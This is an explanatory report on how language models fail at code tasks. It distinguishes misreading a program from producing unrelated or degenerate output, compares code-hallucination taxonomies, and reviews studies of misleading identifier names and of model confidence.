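# How language models fail on code tasks: misreading the program or producing unrelated output

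## What does it mean to misread a program, and what counts as unrelated output?

A large language model is a statistical system that takes in text and produces more text. Programmers use these models for many code tasks, which are tasks whose input or required output is a program. In code explanation, the model must describe a program in English. In output prediction, it must give the value that a program would compute from a given input. In code generation, it must write a program from a written specification. In translation, it must write an equivalent program in another programming language. In review, it must judge whether a program meets a given requirement, and in repair, it must correct a faulty program.

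Models fail at all of these, and many scoring methods record the failure as a single bit. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of how well models comprehend code, contains about the plainest version. Take a program p, an input x and a candidate output y. The label t(p, x, y) is 1 if running p on x gives y, and 0 otherwise. An evaluator can apply the same formula to a model's own answer. Consider one line of Python:

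```python
def f(xs): return [x for x in xs if x % 2]
```

The expression `x % 2` is the remainder after dividing x by 2, which is 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones. Python treats 1 as true and 0 as false, so `f` keeps the odd numbers in a list and drops the rest. `f([1, 2, 3, 5])` therefore returns `[1, 3, 5]`. Suppose three models answer `[2]`, `[1, 3]` and "200 g of flour". All three score 0, but `[2]` is what `f` would return if it kept the even numbers, `[1, 3]` looks like the right rule with one number left out, and "200 g of flour" is unrelated to `f`.

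Code generation has the same problem, though with slightly more varied labels. Automatic graders for programming problems typically return a verdict such as compile error (the program will not build), runtime error (it crashes) or wrong answer, all of which describe symptoms. In *Beyond Pass Rate* (2026), an evaluation of open code models, most wrong-answer programs passed none of their test cases, so the records do not show which programs were nearly right and which were wrong throughout. The same symptom can also arise in different ways. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (2024) sorted the Python syntax errors that Codex, an early OpenAI code model, produced from students' prompts. In 27 cases Codex generated repetitive, degenerate text or print statements from the outdated Python 2. In 81 the function reached a limit of 256 tokens (word fragments) and stopped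 midway. In the other 88 Codex completed the function and then began further code that it left unfinished. These categories do not show whether Codex interpreted the student's request correctly.

### Six replies to one program

Suppose a model receives `f` with the instruction to explain it. Here are six ways for it to fail.

| Reply | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "It keeps the even numbers." | Misinterpretation | About `f`, but false |
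| "It keeps the odd numbers, so f([1,2,3,5]) is [1,3]." | Implementation error | Right rule, wrongly applied: 5 is odd |
| An explanation of quicksort, a sorting algorithm | Unrelated output | About code, but not about this code |
| A recipe for lentil soup | Unrelated output | Text from another domain |
| A long run of repeated symbols | Unrelated output (degenerate text) | About nothing |
| "I can't help with that." | No answer | Nothing to assess |

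A misinterpretation is a reply that addresses the given program or specification but is wrong about what the program does or what the specification asks for. In an implementation error, the model reads the program or specification correctly but makes a mistake in the work that follows. Unrelated output is anything an evaluator cannot connect to the given program or task, whether it comes from another domain or answers a different programming question. Degenerate text is an extreme form of unrelated output and consists of repetition, gibberish, placeholders or fragments that don't answer the task. "No answer" covers refusals, empty replies and replies cut off by the length limit, as well as faults in the test software, which are not the model's failures.

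"Misreading" here describes the model's reply, since the evaluator doesn't observe how the model processes the program. The wrong answer "It keeps the even numbers" could come from confusion about the remainder operator, confusion about what Python counts as true, or a guess. Calling it a misreading means only that the reply is about `f` and describes it incorrectly.

Published taxonomies define these categories differently. The closest match is in *ReFEree* (Bae, Na and colleagues, 2026), for which three annotators checked 300 model-written summaries of Python and Java functions. Of the 384 inconsistencies they recorded, 35% were "functionality inconsistency", which Bae and colleagues describe as a misreading of what the code does, and 33% were "context irrelevant". One example of irrelevant context is a summary of a date-handling function that includes the explanation that UTC is the standard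 by which the world sets its clocks, which is true but isn't about the function. The category is an imperfect match for unrelated output because it also includes claims about purpose and use that cannot be confirmed from the code, such as "`f` belongs to the billing system". That claim is still about `f`, so if it is false it is a misinterpretation.

*Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024) has a "Misinterpretation" category that fits well. In its example, the prompt asked for a number written out in a given alphabet, and the generated code returned the item at that position in the alphabet. The name of the paper's "Non-Prompted Consideration" category is more misleading. The category is for added statements unrelated to the task, but most of them are not unrelated output as defined here. In the paper's example, a function sorts a list of flags when the prompt never mentioned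 sorting. The function is still an attempt at the requested task, based on a mistaken idea of what the task requires. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), which studies models that reject correct code, separates "Misread Spec" from "Added Requirement", but both are misinterpretations as defined here. For example, a model that rejects `f` for not sorting its result has invented a requirement, but its review is still about `f`.

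The label "garbage code" needs the most care. *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* (2024) uses it for programs made only of comments, programs whose body is just `pass` (Python's do-nothing placeholder), and programs that take the wrong logical direction. The first two are degenerate text, but the third is usually a real attempt at the task, so treating the garbage count as a rate of unrelated output overstates that rate.

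### An order for the questions

Labels overlap unless someone fixes an order. The annotators behind *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* gave a single label to only 62.16% of their samples. Another 29.13% got two labels and 8.41% got three. That is fine for a catalogue of bugs and awkward for anyone who wants to count misreadings against unrelated output. Four questions, asked in sequence until one settles the matter, give one label per reply:

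1. Is there an answer at all? If not, the label is no answer.
2. Does it refer to this program or task? If not, it is unrelated output, and degenerate text if it is about nothing whatever.
3. Are its claims about the program true? If they are, the reply is correct as far as it goes.
4. If a claim is false, where did the work go wrong? A fault in the reading makes it a misinterpretation, and a fault in the later work makes it an implementation error.

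In code generation, the program itself is the "claim", because providing code in response to a specification amounts to claiming that the code meets it.

An evaluator must check whether a reply is about `f` before checking whether it is true. Otherwise, a correct explanation of quicksort would pass even if `f` does something else. The evaluator should look for the cause of an error last, because that question only makes sense for a reply that is about `f` and wrong.

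Written definitions and decision rules like these make up a rubric, which a human annotator or a judge can follow. A judge is a language model prompted to grade or label another model's output. Hallucination broadly means output not grounded in the model's input or in fact. It is deliberately not one of the labels, because definitions differ on what it includes.

An evaluator can misjudge even the first question, whether the reply contains an answer. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) treats "malformed output" as a separate failure, in which the reply lacks the tag that the grading software uses to locate the answer. If a person can still find a complete explanation in the reply, it contains an answer and should go on to the next question. An empty reply or a function cut off at the token limit contains no answer. A bare `pass` counts as degenerate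 text, because the model returned it as a finished function. *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* puts these last three cases under "Incomplete Generation".

Finding where the work went wrong is harder. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data-analysis tasks, allows annotators to use its implementation-error label only when the intended logic is substantially correct and the code is wrong. Its examples include joining the right tables on the wrong key and filtering for the right condition with the wrong operator. Under this rule, the label in the odd-numbers task depends on what the model intended. If the specification asks for the odd numbers and the model writes `x % 2 == 0`, that is an implementation error if the model's comment reads "keep the odd numbers", but a misinterpretation if it reads "keep the even numbers".

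A model also has to choose an algorithm between reading a problem and writing the code. *Idea First, Code Later* (2026) examines the prose solutions that models write for competitive programming problems, and separates errors in understanding the problem from errors in the algorithm. Understanding errors were less common than algorithm errors, though more frequent among open-weight models. A bad algorithm for a correctly understood problem counts as an implementation error here, so the label is broader than in *LongDS-Bench*.

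Sometimes a reply is too short to show what went wrong. A bare `[1, 3]` could come from a model that applied the rule but lost the 5, or from one that took the input to be `[1, 2, 3]`. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) lists the second fault as "Input Misread", separate from computation errors. If the reply shows the shortened list, the label is misinterpretation, but if it repeats the full list and still drops the 5, the label is implementation error. If the reply shows no working, the label should be "wrong, cause unknown".

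An evaluator also cannot tell from the result alone whether a model read the program correctly. In *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked three models to repair bugs and show some understanding of them, for instance by naming the tests that expose the bug or the lines that run. Accurate answers generally accompanied successful repairs, but some accompanied failed ones, and some repairs passed the tests even though the model made false statements about the program.

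### Cases on the boundary

Quicksort is an easy example of the right language and the wrong program. "It counts the odd numbers in the list" is harder to classify. It is false of `f` but correctly describes a different function, which Smith, Fowler and colleagues (2025) gave students as an exam question in *ReDefining Code Comprehension*. The evaluator can decide by looking for the part of the given program that the claim gets wrong. In `f`, "odd" matches the test `x % 2` and "list" matches the parameter. Only the returned value is wrong, so the claim is a misinterpretation. A description of quicksort is unrelated output because it involves pivots and partitions, and nothing in `f` corresponds to either.

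Human markers have long struggled to tell a misreading from an unrelated answer. In *Reliably Classifying Novice Programmer Exam Responses using the SOLO Taxonomy* (2008), Clear, Whalley and colleagues had three raters classify students' explanations of short programs. One student wrote of a program that added up the numbers in an array, "It counts the number of index spaces used in the array." All three raters thought this might be a summary with a minor error, but two thought it might also be a guess, a category for summaries far removed from what the code does. The final scheme dropped the guess category, and its lowest level includes both answers that show a serious lack of programming knowledge and answers unrelated to the question. That may be adequate for marking exams, but it doesn't separate misreading a program from producing unrelated output.

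A reply can also start on topic and drift. When an answer had several faults, Lehtinen, Koutcheme and Hellas (2024), in *Let's Ask AI About Their Programs*, labelled only the "decisive error", the first detectable fault from top to bottom. They did this because a model generates each token from the text so far, so an early fault affects everything after it. An evaluator can apply the same rule to drift by checking the reply sentence by sentence. If a reply wrongly says "It keeps the even numbers" and then turns into a recipe, it is a misinterpretation, because the false claim comes first. If it opens with a correct sentence, such as "This function takes a list called xs", the recipe is the first fault and the reply counts as unrelated output.

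The rule also labels a complete and correct explanation as unrelated output if it ends with a recipe, which is harsh because a reader could still use the explanation. Sentence-level labels are less harsh. Bae and colleagues check every sentence against four criteria and average the results, so a five-sentence summary with one stray sentence that fails one criterion still passes 19 of 20 checks and scores 0.95. It seems best to keep both the decisive label and the sentence labels.

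An explanation can be true of a program and still count as unrelated output if it doesn't refer to anything specific to that program. "This function takes an input, processes it and returns a result" is true of `f`, but it is equally true of a function that sorts names or converts currencies. The test is whether the explanation would fit another program just as well.

"It filters a list" is vague too, but it would be wrong about a sorting function, so it does refer to `f`. It is true but incomplete, so it is neither a misreading nor unrelated output. Such incompleteness is common. In *Evaluating the Use of LLMs for Documentation to Code Traceability* (Alor, Khatoonabadi and Shihab, 2025), a judge assessed models' explanations of how passages of documentation relate to code. On average, 39.3% of the errors were missing key details, 30.0% were incomplete explanations, and 6.3% were misinterpretations.

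Vague answers can also pass checks that seem rigorous. Smith and colleagues had students describe a function by naming it, gave the name to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and tested whether the code it generated behaved like the original. For a function that counts strings of a given length, the name `count_strings` passed, although it leaves out the length. Smith and colleagues attributed this to good guesswork by the model, which was also given the function's parameters. When they required five generated functions to pass instead of one, `count_strings` failed, but the equally unclear `count_same_length` still passed.

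A misinterpretation presupposes a fact about what the program does or what the task asks. Anyone can find out what a program does by running it, but a specification may not settle what the task asks. "Return the odd items" could mean the odd numbers or the items in odd positions, and a model that picks one has not misread anything. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) creates such gaps by deleting details from complete requirements. In one task, the deleted sentence guaranteed that a stack always holds at least one card. The model wrote correct code with the sentence in place, but without it the model wrote incorrect code and asked no clarifying question. Evaluators can call that an incorrect interpretation because the full requirement exists. An evaluator who has only the shortened text has less basis for that judgment. More careful prompts will not always help, because people often cannot state everything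 they expect until a counterexample exposes the omission, as *The Verification Horizon* (2026) points out. It is safer to reserve "misinterpretation" for replies that contradict something in the written task.

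## Does either failure count as hallucination, and why does the difference matter?

Some published definitions count both failures as hallucinations, while others count only misinterpretation or only unrelated output. Researchers borrowed the word from text generation, where it already had several meanings, and adapted it to code in inconsistent ways. So a reader can't tell from a statement like "the model hallucinates on 40% of tasks" which failure makes up the 40%.

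### Definitions from text generation

The narrowest sense of "hallucination" comes from machine translation. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as a translation "entirely untethered from the source material". A system that translates "the dog is asleep" as "the cat is asleep" has made an ordinary mistake, while one that returns a passage about shipping tariffs has hallucinated. For `f`, the one-line function that keeps the odd numbers in a list, the recipe for lentil soup would count as a hallucination in this sense, but "It keeps the even numbers" would not.

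Research on other kinds of text generation distinguishes intrinsic from extrinsic hallucination, but this distinction doesn't fully match the one between misinterpretation and unrelated output. In the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), intrinsic output contradicts the source, and extrinsic output adds material that the source cannot confirm. Under this definition, the even numbers are intrinsic because they contradict `f`, and the soup recipe is extrinsic because `f` neither confirms nor contradicts it. But "`f` belongs to the billing system" is also extrinsic, even though it is about `f`. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) instead calls a hallucination intrinsic if a checker can detect it from the input and output alone, and extrinsic if the checker needs further information. Under that definition the recipe is intrinsic,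 because a checker needs only `f` and the recipe to see that they are unrelated.

Later surveys sort hallucinations by faithfulness, which is consistency with the given source, and factuality, which is agreement with the real world. Both failures are unfaithful to `f`. *HuDEx* (2025), a paper on detecting hallucinations, explicitly counts replies unrelated to the instructions or the supplied content as hallucinations. An unrelated but correct explanation of quicksort is factual but unfaithful. A misreading can be both unfaithful and factually wrong. For example, a model that writes "Python treats 0 as true, so `f` keeps the even numbers" gets a fact about Python wrong and misreads `f` as a result.

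*Large Language Models Hallucination* also divides unfaithful output into instruction, context and logical subtypes. The soup output belongs to the instruction subtype, since the model was supposed to explain a program. The quicksort explanation is harder to separate from a misreading. The model did explain something, as instructed, but its explanation conflicts with the supplied program. The misreading "It keeps the even numbers" has the same fault.

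*LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) starts from another division. Input-conflicting output departs from what the user supplied, context-conflicting output contradicts something the model wrote earlier, and fact-conflicting output contradicts established knowledge. Misinterpretation and unrelated output are both input-conflicting, so this division does not separate them. It is more useful for implementation errors. For example, "It keeps the odd numbers, so f([1,2,3,5]) is [1,3]" is context-conflicting because the answer omits 5, which the rule would keep. An evaluator can see this contradiction only if the model states the rule.

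Hallucination still has no unified framework, which *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes as a significant obstacle to benchmarking. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reviews a proposal to drop factuality from the definition and judge only whether a response matches the evidence the model was supposed to use. When a model explains code, that evidence is the program, so both failures would count as hallucination under this proposal.

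### Where the two failures land in code taxonomies

*CodeTD* (Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest definition for code, counting any generated code as a hallucination if it doesn't solve the problem in the prompt, whatever the root cause. *CodeHalu* (Tian, Yan and colleagues, 2024) has a similar definition, in which a code hallucination looks plausible but doesn't run as expected or doesn't meet the requirements. It treats errors that stop a program from running as a subset of hallucinations.

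Tian and colleagues do separate some unrelated output. Their detection algorithm checks for stuttering, endless enumeration and gibberish before it runs the tests. In one example, a model asked to simulate a battle on a grid kept defining nearly identical helper functions until it hit the length limit, and Python reported a syntax error. They attribute the failure to the repetition and classify such cases as "logic breakdown", although their definition requires syntactically correct code, so the example fits it awkwardly. In this report's terms, the output is degenerate text, because the repetition began before the cut-off. Their companion class, "logic deviation", is much more mixed. It covers programs that run but return the wrong result, so it combines misinterpretations, many implementation errors and any fluent program written for some other task.

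Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Functional Correctness*, use a stricter test. They want to count an error as hallucination only when the model fails to retain or recall information, not when it has the information but reasons badly with it. The output rarely shows which happened, so as a proxy they require the code to conflict immediately and obviously with an established fact from the requirements, the surrounding code or general knowledge.

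Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two wrong programs for a task that defines a "Tribonacci" sequence. The task gives the value at position 1 as 3, and each later odd position depends partly on the value after it. One program sets the value at position 1 to 1, which directly contradicts the task, so they count it as a hallucination. The other program has the right starting values and formula, but it tries to read the next value before computing it. They exclude this as a reasoning error. In this report's terms, the wrong starting value is a misinterpretation and the premature lookup is an implementation error, so the two schemes agree on this pair. The schemes differ on other cases, because Liu and colleagues also exclude those where a model interprets the requirements in a way that leads to incorrect logic without directly conflicting with them, and some of those would be misinterpretations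 here.

Liu and colleagues also exclude degenerate text from their definition of hallucination. They call it "Invalid Generation", meaning code that is structurally incomplete or lacks coherent meaning. This is roughly the reverse of how the term is used in machine translation, where incoherent output is the standard case of hallucination and a local misreading doesn't qualify. Liu and colleagues would presumably classify a coherent program for the wrong task as "Behavior Conflicting", alongside ordinary misreadings.

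The hallucination rate depends heavily on the definition. Liu and colleagues examined 3,120 programs from five models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, and found 1,212 hallucinatory snippets in 1,134 of them. Conflicts with the requirements made up 39.60% of the snippets, conflicts with general knowledge 34.90%, and inconsistencies within the code 25.50%. But 1,962 of the programs contained errors, and 899 of those had no hallucination by their definition. The hallucination rate is therefore 36% by their definition and about 63% if every faulty program counts. Another 71 programs had a hallucination but no error, for example because they contained useless statements that didn't affect the result.

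An earlier version of the study used different categories, which Voronkova and colleagues list as intent conflicting, inconsistency, repetition, knowledge conflicting and dead code. *Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs*, a survey by Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), also records a type called "overall semantic conflicting", and the name suggests a contrast with conflicts confined to part of a program. Neither that type nor repetition is among the twelve types in the later version. Dropping the "overall" type matters less here than it may seem, because "overall" describes how much of the task a program gets wrong, not whether the program is related to the task. A function that returns the largest number when the task asked for the smallest conflicts with the whole task, but it is still a misreading.

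Zhang and colleagues studied functions that depend on the rest of a software project, and none of the eight types in their classification covers unrelated output. An annotator who found a program that belonged to another task would have to label it a conflict with the task requirements, which was their largest group at 43.53%. Most of the conflicts they recorded were functional, such as code that ignored a requested time zone. The rest concerned unstated expectations, such as loading a configuration file by an unsafe method when a safe one exists. Programs for other tasks may have been rare in their data, but the published categories can't show that.

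Categories also change meaning when surveys merge them. Lee and colleagues file the "garbage code" of *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* under "code smell", a group of maintainability problems that they describe as not critical for security or performance. In the original study, however, the two kinds of output most likely to fail every test were meaningless snippets and programs made only of comments. Among failed tasks with prompts longer than 150 words, 64.0% of the outputs were garbage code, but this figure includes real attempts that went in the wrong direction, so an unknown part of it is misinterpretation rather than unrelated output.

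For code summaries, Bae and colleagues come closest to using "hallucination" only for unrelated output. They attribute errors in summaries to "hallucination or misinterpretation of code semantics", as if these were alternatives. They describe irrelevant context as apparently hallucinated, but don't describe wrong functionality that way. Liu and colleagues report that Rahman and Kundu take a similar view, distinguishing hallucinated output from merely incorrect output partly by its irrelevance to the given context.

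### The perfect-debugger test

Other researchers have tried to separate hallucinations from ordinary errors. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) lists this as an open problem and suggests that only hallucinations involve confident but unfounded output. Confidence doesn't help much here, since "It keeps the even numbers" sounds as confident as a correct answer would. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) uses the word only for output that conflicts with facts, which for code means existing libraries, their interfaces and any context the user provided. On this view, a call to a function that doesn't exist is a hallucination, but a syntax error isn't, because it resembles a mistake in grammar.

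Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) offer a more practical test in *Refusing the Impossible*, a study of requests that no program can satisfy. They ask whether a perfect debugger could fix the code without changing what the code is grounded in. It could fix a quicksort with a wrong boundary, because the algorithm is real and the repair is small, so that fault is an error. Code that imports a nonexistent module is a hallucination, because no debugging will help until someone replaces the import.

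By this test, most misreadings in code generation are errors. If the task asks for the odd numbers and the model writes `x % 2 == 0`, a debugger can fix the code by changing one comparison. Explanations are less clear to classify. Dasu and colleagues define hallucination to include any claim that cannot hold, and "It keeps the even numbers" is such a claim about `f`. Confusing odd with even could therefore count as an error in generated code but as a hallucination in an explanation.

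Unrelated output is harder still to classify as hallucination. A working quicksort offered in place of `f` has no bugs and doesn't refer to anything that doesn't exist, although someone debugging it would have to discard it to satisfy the task. Dasu and colleagues list "task substitution" and "degenerate output" among the behaviours of a hallucinating model, but these categories also cover other failures. Task substitution includes dropping a constraint without saying so, which is often a misreading, and degenerate output includes giving no answer at all.

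The table shows how four of these definitions classify the Tribonacci programs and two kinds of unrelated output. Some cells are inferences from the definitions, because the papers don't discuss each other's examples.

| Output | Voronkova and colleagues | Tian and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Dasu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong starting value | Hallucination | Hallucination (logic deviation) | Hallucination | Error |
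| Value read before it exists | Hallucination | Hallucination (structure access) | Error | Error |
| Working program for another task | Hallucination | Hallucination (logic deviation) | Hallucination | Unclear |
| Repetition up to the length limit | Hallucination | Hallucination (logic breakdown) | Excluded | Hallucination |

The wrong starting value is hard to classify under Dasu and colleagues' definition. It is an error by their test, because a debugger can replace a 1 with a 3, yet they also mention "a plausible but wrong constant" as an example of a hallucination that is hard to catch. No definition in the table separates misinterpretation from all unrelated output, so an evaluator who wants that distinction has to label the two directly.

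### Two models that fail equally often

Suppose two models each attempt 100 code tasks and each fails 40. Model A misreads the program 36 times and produces unrelated output 4 times. Model B misreads it 10 times and produces unrelated output 30 times. Suppose too that the misreadings are all obvious contradictions of the task and the unrelated outputs are all gibberish. Each model's number of hallucinations then depends on the definition:

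| Definition of hallucination | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Any failure (Voronkova and colleagues) | 40 | 40 |
| Obvious conflict with the task (Liu and colleagues) | 36 | 10 |
| Output untethered from its source (machine translation) | 4 | 30 |

By these definitions the models are tied, or A is far worse, or B is far worse.

The pooled figure also doesn't show how often each model misreads the programs it addresses. Model A addressed the program in 96 replies and misread it in 36 of them, or 37.5%. Model B addressed the program in 70 replies and misread it in 10, or about 14%. If B stopped producing unrelated output and misread the other 30 programs at the same rate, it would get about 4 of them wrong and fail about 14 tasks in all. The same change would hardly help A, which would still fail 37 or 38. This estimate assumes that B's unrelated outputs fell on tasks of ordinary difficulty,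 and if they fell on the hardest ones, B would probably misread more than 4.

For model A, the evaluator should next examine semantic reasoning, or how well the model works out what code does. The evaluator can start by grouping the 36 misreadings by the part of the program the model got wrong, such as an operator, a branch or the end of a loop. If many involve the remainder operator, the evaluator can rewrite `f` with an explicit comparison, `x % 2 == 1`, and see whether the answers improve. It also helps to ask the model what `f` returns for a few short lists. A model that calls `f` a filter for even numbers but correctly returns `[1, 3, 5]` for `[1, 2, 3, 5]` can apply the rule but has trouble describing it. In code generation, the evaluator can ask the model to restate the requirement before writing code.

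For model B, those exercises would be premature. The evaluator should first check the prompt format, since a chat model expects particular markers around the user's message and may ramble without them. The evaluator should then check the log, which should contain the exact text that reached the model, to confirm that the program was complete and legible. If both are in order, the model may have had too little training on the relevant language. Sorting the 30 outputs by programming language may reveal that nearly all of them involve one obscure language that was rare in the training data. The first two checks take little effort, and a fault in the prompt format or the input would make the benchmark score a poor measure of the model's ability.

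Tian and colleagues found something like this. Mistral-7B and WizardCoder-7B, both long superseded, had overall hallucination rates of 49.76% and 50.10%. On the 1,169 samples for logic breakdown, their rates were 0.17% and 72.37%, or about 2 cases against 846. Mistral's higher rates on other kinds of error offset this difference, chiefly on naming errors such as undefined variables, where its rate was 46.79% and WizardCoder's was 22.34%. Tian and colleagues chose samples on which each type of failure was already common across models, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. They show that two models can have nearly the same overall rate even when one repeats itself in hundreds of samples and the other in almost none.

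The two failures also harm users to different degrees. Someone who asks about `f` and receives a soup recipe will ignore it, while someone who reads that `f` keeps the even numbers may build on that. Dasu and colleagues rank a hallucination as more severe the harder it is to detect and fix. By that standard, model A is more dangerous than model B, at least when B's output is as obviously unrelated as a soup recipe. Some unrelated output is harder to spot. Bae and colleagues consider irrelevant context more deceptive than a misreading, because the invented purpose or usage in their examples reads like fact.

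### Is the distinction worth making?

One objection is that the difference doesn't matter because both models fail the task. Voronkova and colleagues take this position when they say that detecting incorrect code is what matters in practice. They are right for some decisions. A programmer deciding whether to accept a generated function only needs to know whether it works, and the same information is enough for a leaderboard of pass rates.

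Their own detector illustrates what the pooled label leaves out. It uses the model's attention map, a table of weights indicating how strongly each token draws on the tokens before it, to compute how closely the generated code connects to the prompt. A classifier trained on test results then predicts whether the code is correct. This approach assumes that hallucination commonly occurs when attention drifts away from the prompt, which is a reasonable explanation for unrelated output but a less obvious one for a model that attends closely to the words "odd numbers" and then gets the condition backwards.

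For code from DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, the detector scored 86.4 on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, and 69.2 on the more practical BigCodeBench. A score of 50 is chance, and 100 means the detector ranked all correct code above all incorrect code. The BigCodeBench score may be lower because the detector catches drift but misses misreadings, and BigCodeBench has more misreadings, or simply because its tasks are harder. Since the code is labeled only as pass or fail, the published scores don't show which explanation is right, which someone trying to improve the detector would want to know.

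A more serious objection is that a label for the output doesn't identify its cause. Suppose a fault in the test software drops the condition from `f`, so that the model receives only `[x for x in xs]` and replies that the function copies a list. Measured against the real `f`, this is a misinterpretation, but the model read what it received correctly, so improving its semantic reasoning wouldn't fix the problem. Conversely, a model that can't make sense of an unfamiliar program may explain quicksort instead, in which case poor comprehension causes the unrelated output.

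Published attempts to assign causes support this. Annotators for Liu and colleagues attributed 80.86% of the hallucinatory samples to "model-related causes", but they used this label whenever the prompt had no obvious flaw, so it is a catch-all. Cai and colleagues similarly argue that in program repair, the final patch alone can't show whether a model misunderstood the bug. The models in their study named exactly the right bug-exposing tests for only 23.0% to 40.9% of the bugs, but sometimes wrote a patch that passed even after naming the wrong tests.

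Some taxonomies include a cause in the name of the symptom, which is riskier. Tian and colleagues say that a program tries to access a list position that doesn't exist because the model misinterpreted the data structure. The second Tribonacci program makes this error, but Liu and colleagues attribute it to a mistake in the order of computation. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by classifying only what is observable in the code, so their categories apply regardless of the model's design or training data. That also seems the better policy for the two failures discussed here.

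Given this objection, the evaluator can still use the labels to decide which cause to check first, but needs an experiment to confirm it. Liu and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind. They had attributed nine faulty outputs from one model at least partly to missing knowledge, and seven of these misused a library or the surrounding project. When they added relevant project code to the prompts, only two outputs still had that fault. They also rewrote four prompts that they had judged ambiguous or incomplete, and only one still led to a hallucination. These numbers are tiny, but the evaluator can use the same method on models A and B. If B's unrelated outputs disappear once the evaluator corrects the prompt format, the format was at fault. If they persist, the evaluator tests the next possible cause.

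## When do models misread a program but stay on topic?

One way to find out what makes a model misread a program is to change how the program looks without changing what it does. Names are the easiest thing to change, because Python ignores their meaning. This function behaves exactly like `f`:

```python
def keep_evens(xs): return [x for x in xs if x % 2]
```

A function may have a name that refers to even numbers but a condition that keeps odd ones. A model that describes this function as keeping even numbers has probably relied on the name instead of the condition.

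### Misleading names

Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, ran this kind of test on seven small open models and compared them with 50 computer science students from an earlier study. The task was to predict the outputs of 20 short functions, ten in Python and ten in JavaScript. Each function came in five versions that return the same result. Two of the versions use "flattened" control flow, in which a central loop and a state variable decide which step runs next. The table shows the accuracy of the students and the two strongest models.

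| Version | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SmolLM3-3B | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.8% | 45.0% | 40.5% |
| Meaningless names | 64.2% | 44.0% | 38.7% |
| Misleading names | 51.8% | 34.2% | 38.0% |
| Flattened | 57.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% |
| Flattened, with meaningless names | 56.2% | 33.0% | 31.1% |

The other five models never reached 25%, so their scores could not drop much. All seven date from 2023 to 2025 and are far weaker than the best current models.

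Meaningless names hardly lowered the two strongest models' scores, while misleading names lowered them by 10 to 12 points. Both versions of a program have the same structure and need the same arithmetic, so ordinary slips should be about as common in each. The extra wrong answers are therefore probably misreadings, although Le and colleagues scored only exact matches and didn't label individual errors. Longer replies don't seem to explain the difference either. In a larger set of programs, wrong answers averaged 1,011 reasoning tokens with meaningless names and 1,014 with misleading ones.

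Most of the effect came from JavaScript. When misleading names replaced meaningless ones, SmolLM3-3B's score fell from 45.2% to 26.4% on the JavaScript functions, but only from 42.8% to 42.0% on the Python ones. With ten functions per language, a few unusually deceptive names could produce that gap. The most experienced students did better with misleading names (55.6%) than with meaningless ones (44.0%), but no model did. Le and colleagues suggest that these students relied on the structure of the code, though the group was small.

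A wrong output isn't always a misreading, because some runs end without a final answer. SmolLM3-3B was right in 49.6% of the runs in which it gave a final answer but in only about 39% of all runs, which implies that roughly a fifth of its runs ended without one. Some of the prompts limited replies to 50 tokens.

Le and colleagues also tested whether misleading names make models misread programs confidently. They measured confidence by the probability that a model assigned to the tokens of its own reply, and counted a wrong answer as a confident error if its confidence was at least one standard deviation above the average for that model and prompt. Confident errors made up 10% of replies (8 of 80) when the names were especially misleading and the model was also unusually uncertain around them, and about 5% (10 of 202) when neither was true. Both counts of errors are small. Across 50 tasks,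 replacing meaningless names with misleading ones made wrong answers more confident on 24 and less confident on 26. The loss of accuracy is therefore much better supported than the claim about confidence.

High confidence isn't a reliable sign that a model has misread the program. Accuracy collapsed among the most confident tenth of replies. Le and colleagues say the models had probably entered repetitive loops, in which each next token was nearly certain. Those replies would then be degenerate text rather than misreadings.

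Le and colleagues used the Block Model, a scheme from computing education with four levels of comprehension, to locate the failures. In `f`, the remainder operator is an atom, the filtering condition is a block, the flow of numbers from `xs` into the result is a relation, and the macro level is the function's overall purpose, which is to keep the odd numbers.

For atoms, Le and colleagues measured the change in the names' meanings; for blocks and relations, the extra machinery that flattening adds; and for the macro level, the length of the model's reasoning. They didn't assign individual answers to these levels, so the levels show which features of a program go along with failure, but can't be used to diagnose a particular wrong answer.

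The flattening results give some support to the idea that models lose track of a program's state, meaning the current values of its variables and the point it has reached. Accuracy was lower on flattened Python programs with more states, but the correlation was weak (about −0.2). Le and colleagues infer that the models failed to reconstruct the state of the running program, but programs that flatten into more states may be harder for other reasons.

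### Familiar functions and apparent intent

A familiar name can also prompt a model to recall what such a function normally does. *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a Java function called `binomialCoefficient`, which counts the ways to choose k items from n. The model recognised the name, recalled the formula and correctly answered 3. When Rong and colleagues removed the name and added useless statements to the code, the model worked through it line by line and again answered 3. Recalling the formula gave the right answer because the function does what its name suggests. If the function had a bug, recalling the formula would give the intended value rather than the actual output.

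In the main experiment, models judged whether statements about a program's result were true or false. Replacing the identifiers with meaningless names reduced the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, from 76.49% to 40.20% on one set of Java programs and from 83.11% to 74.51% on another. Random guessing would score 50%, and meaningless names give a model no obvious reason to do worse than chance. Some replies may not have contained a usable answer, so it would be unsafe to attribute the whole drop to misreading.

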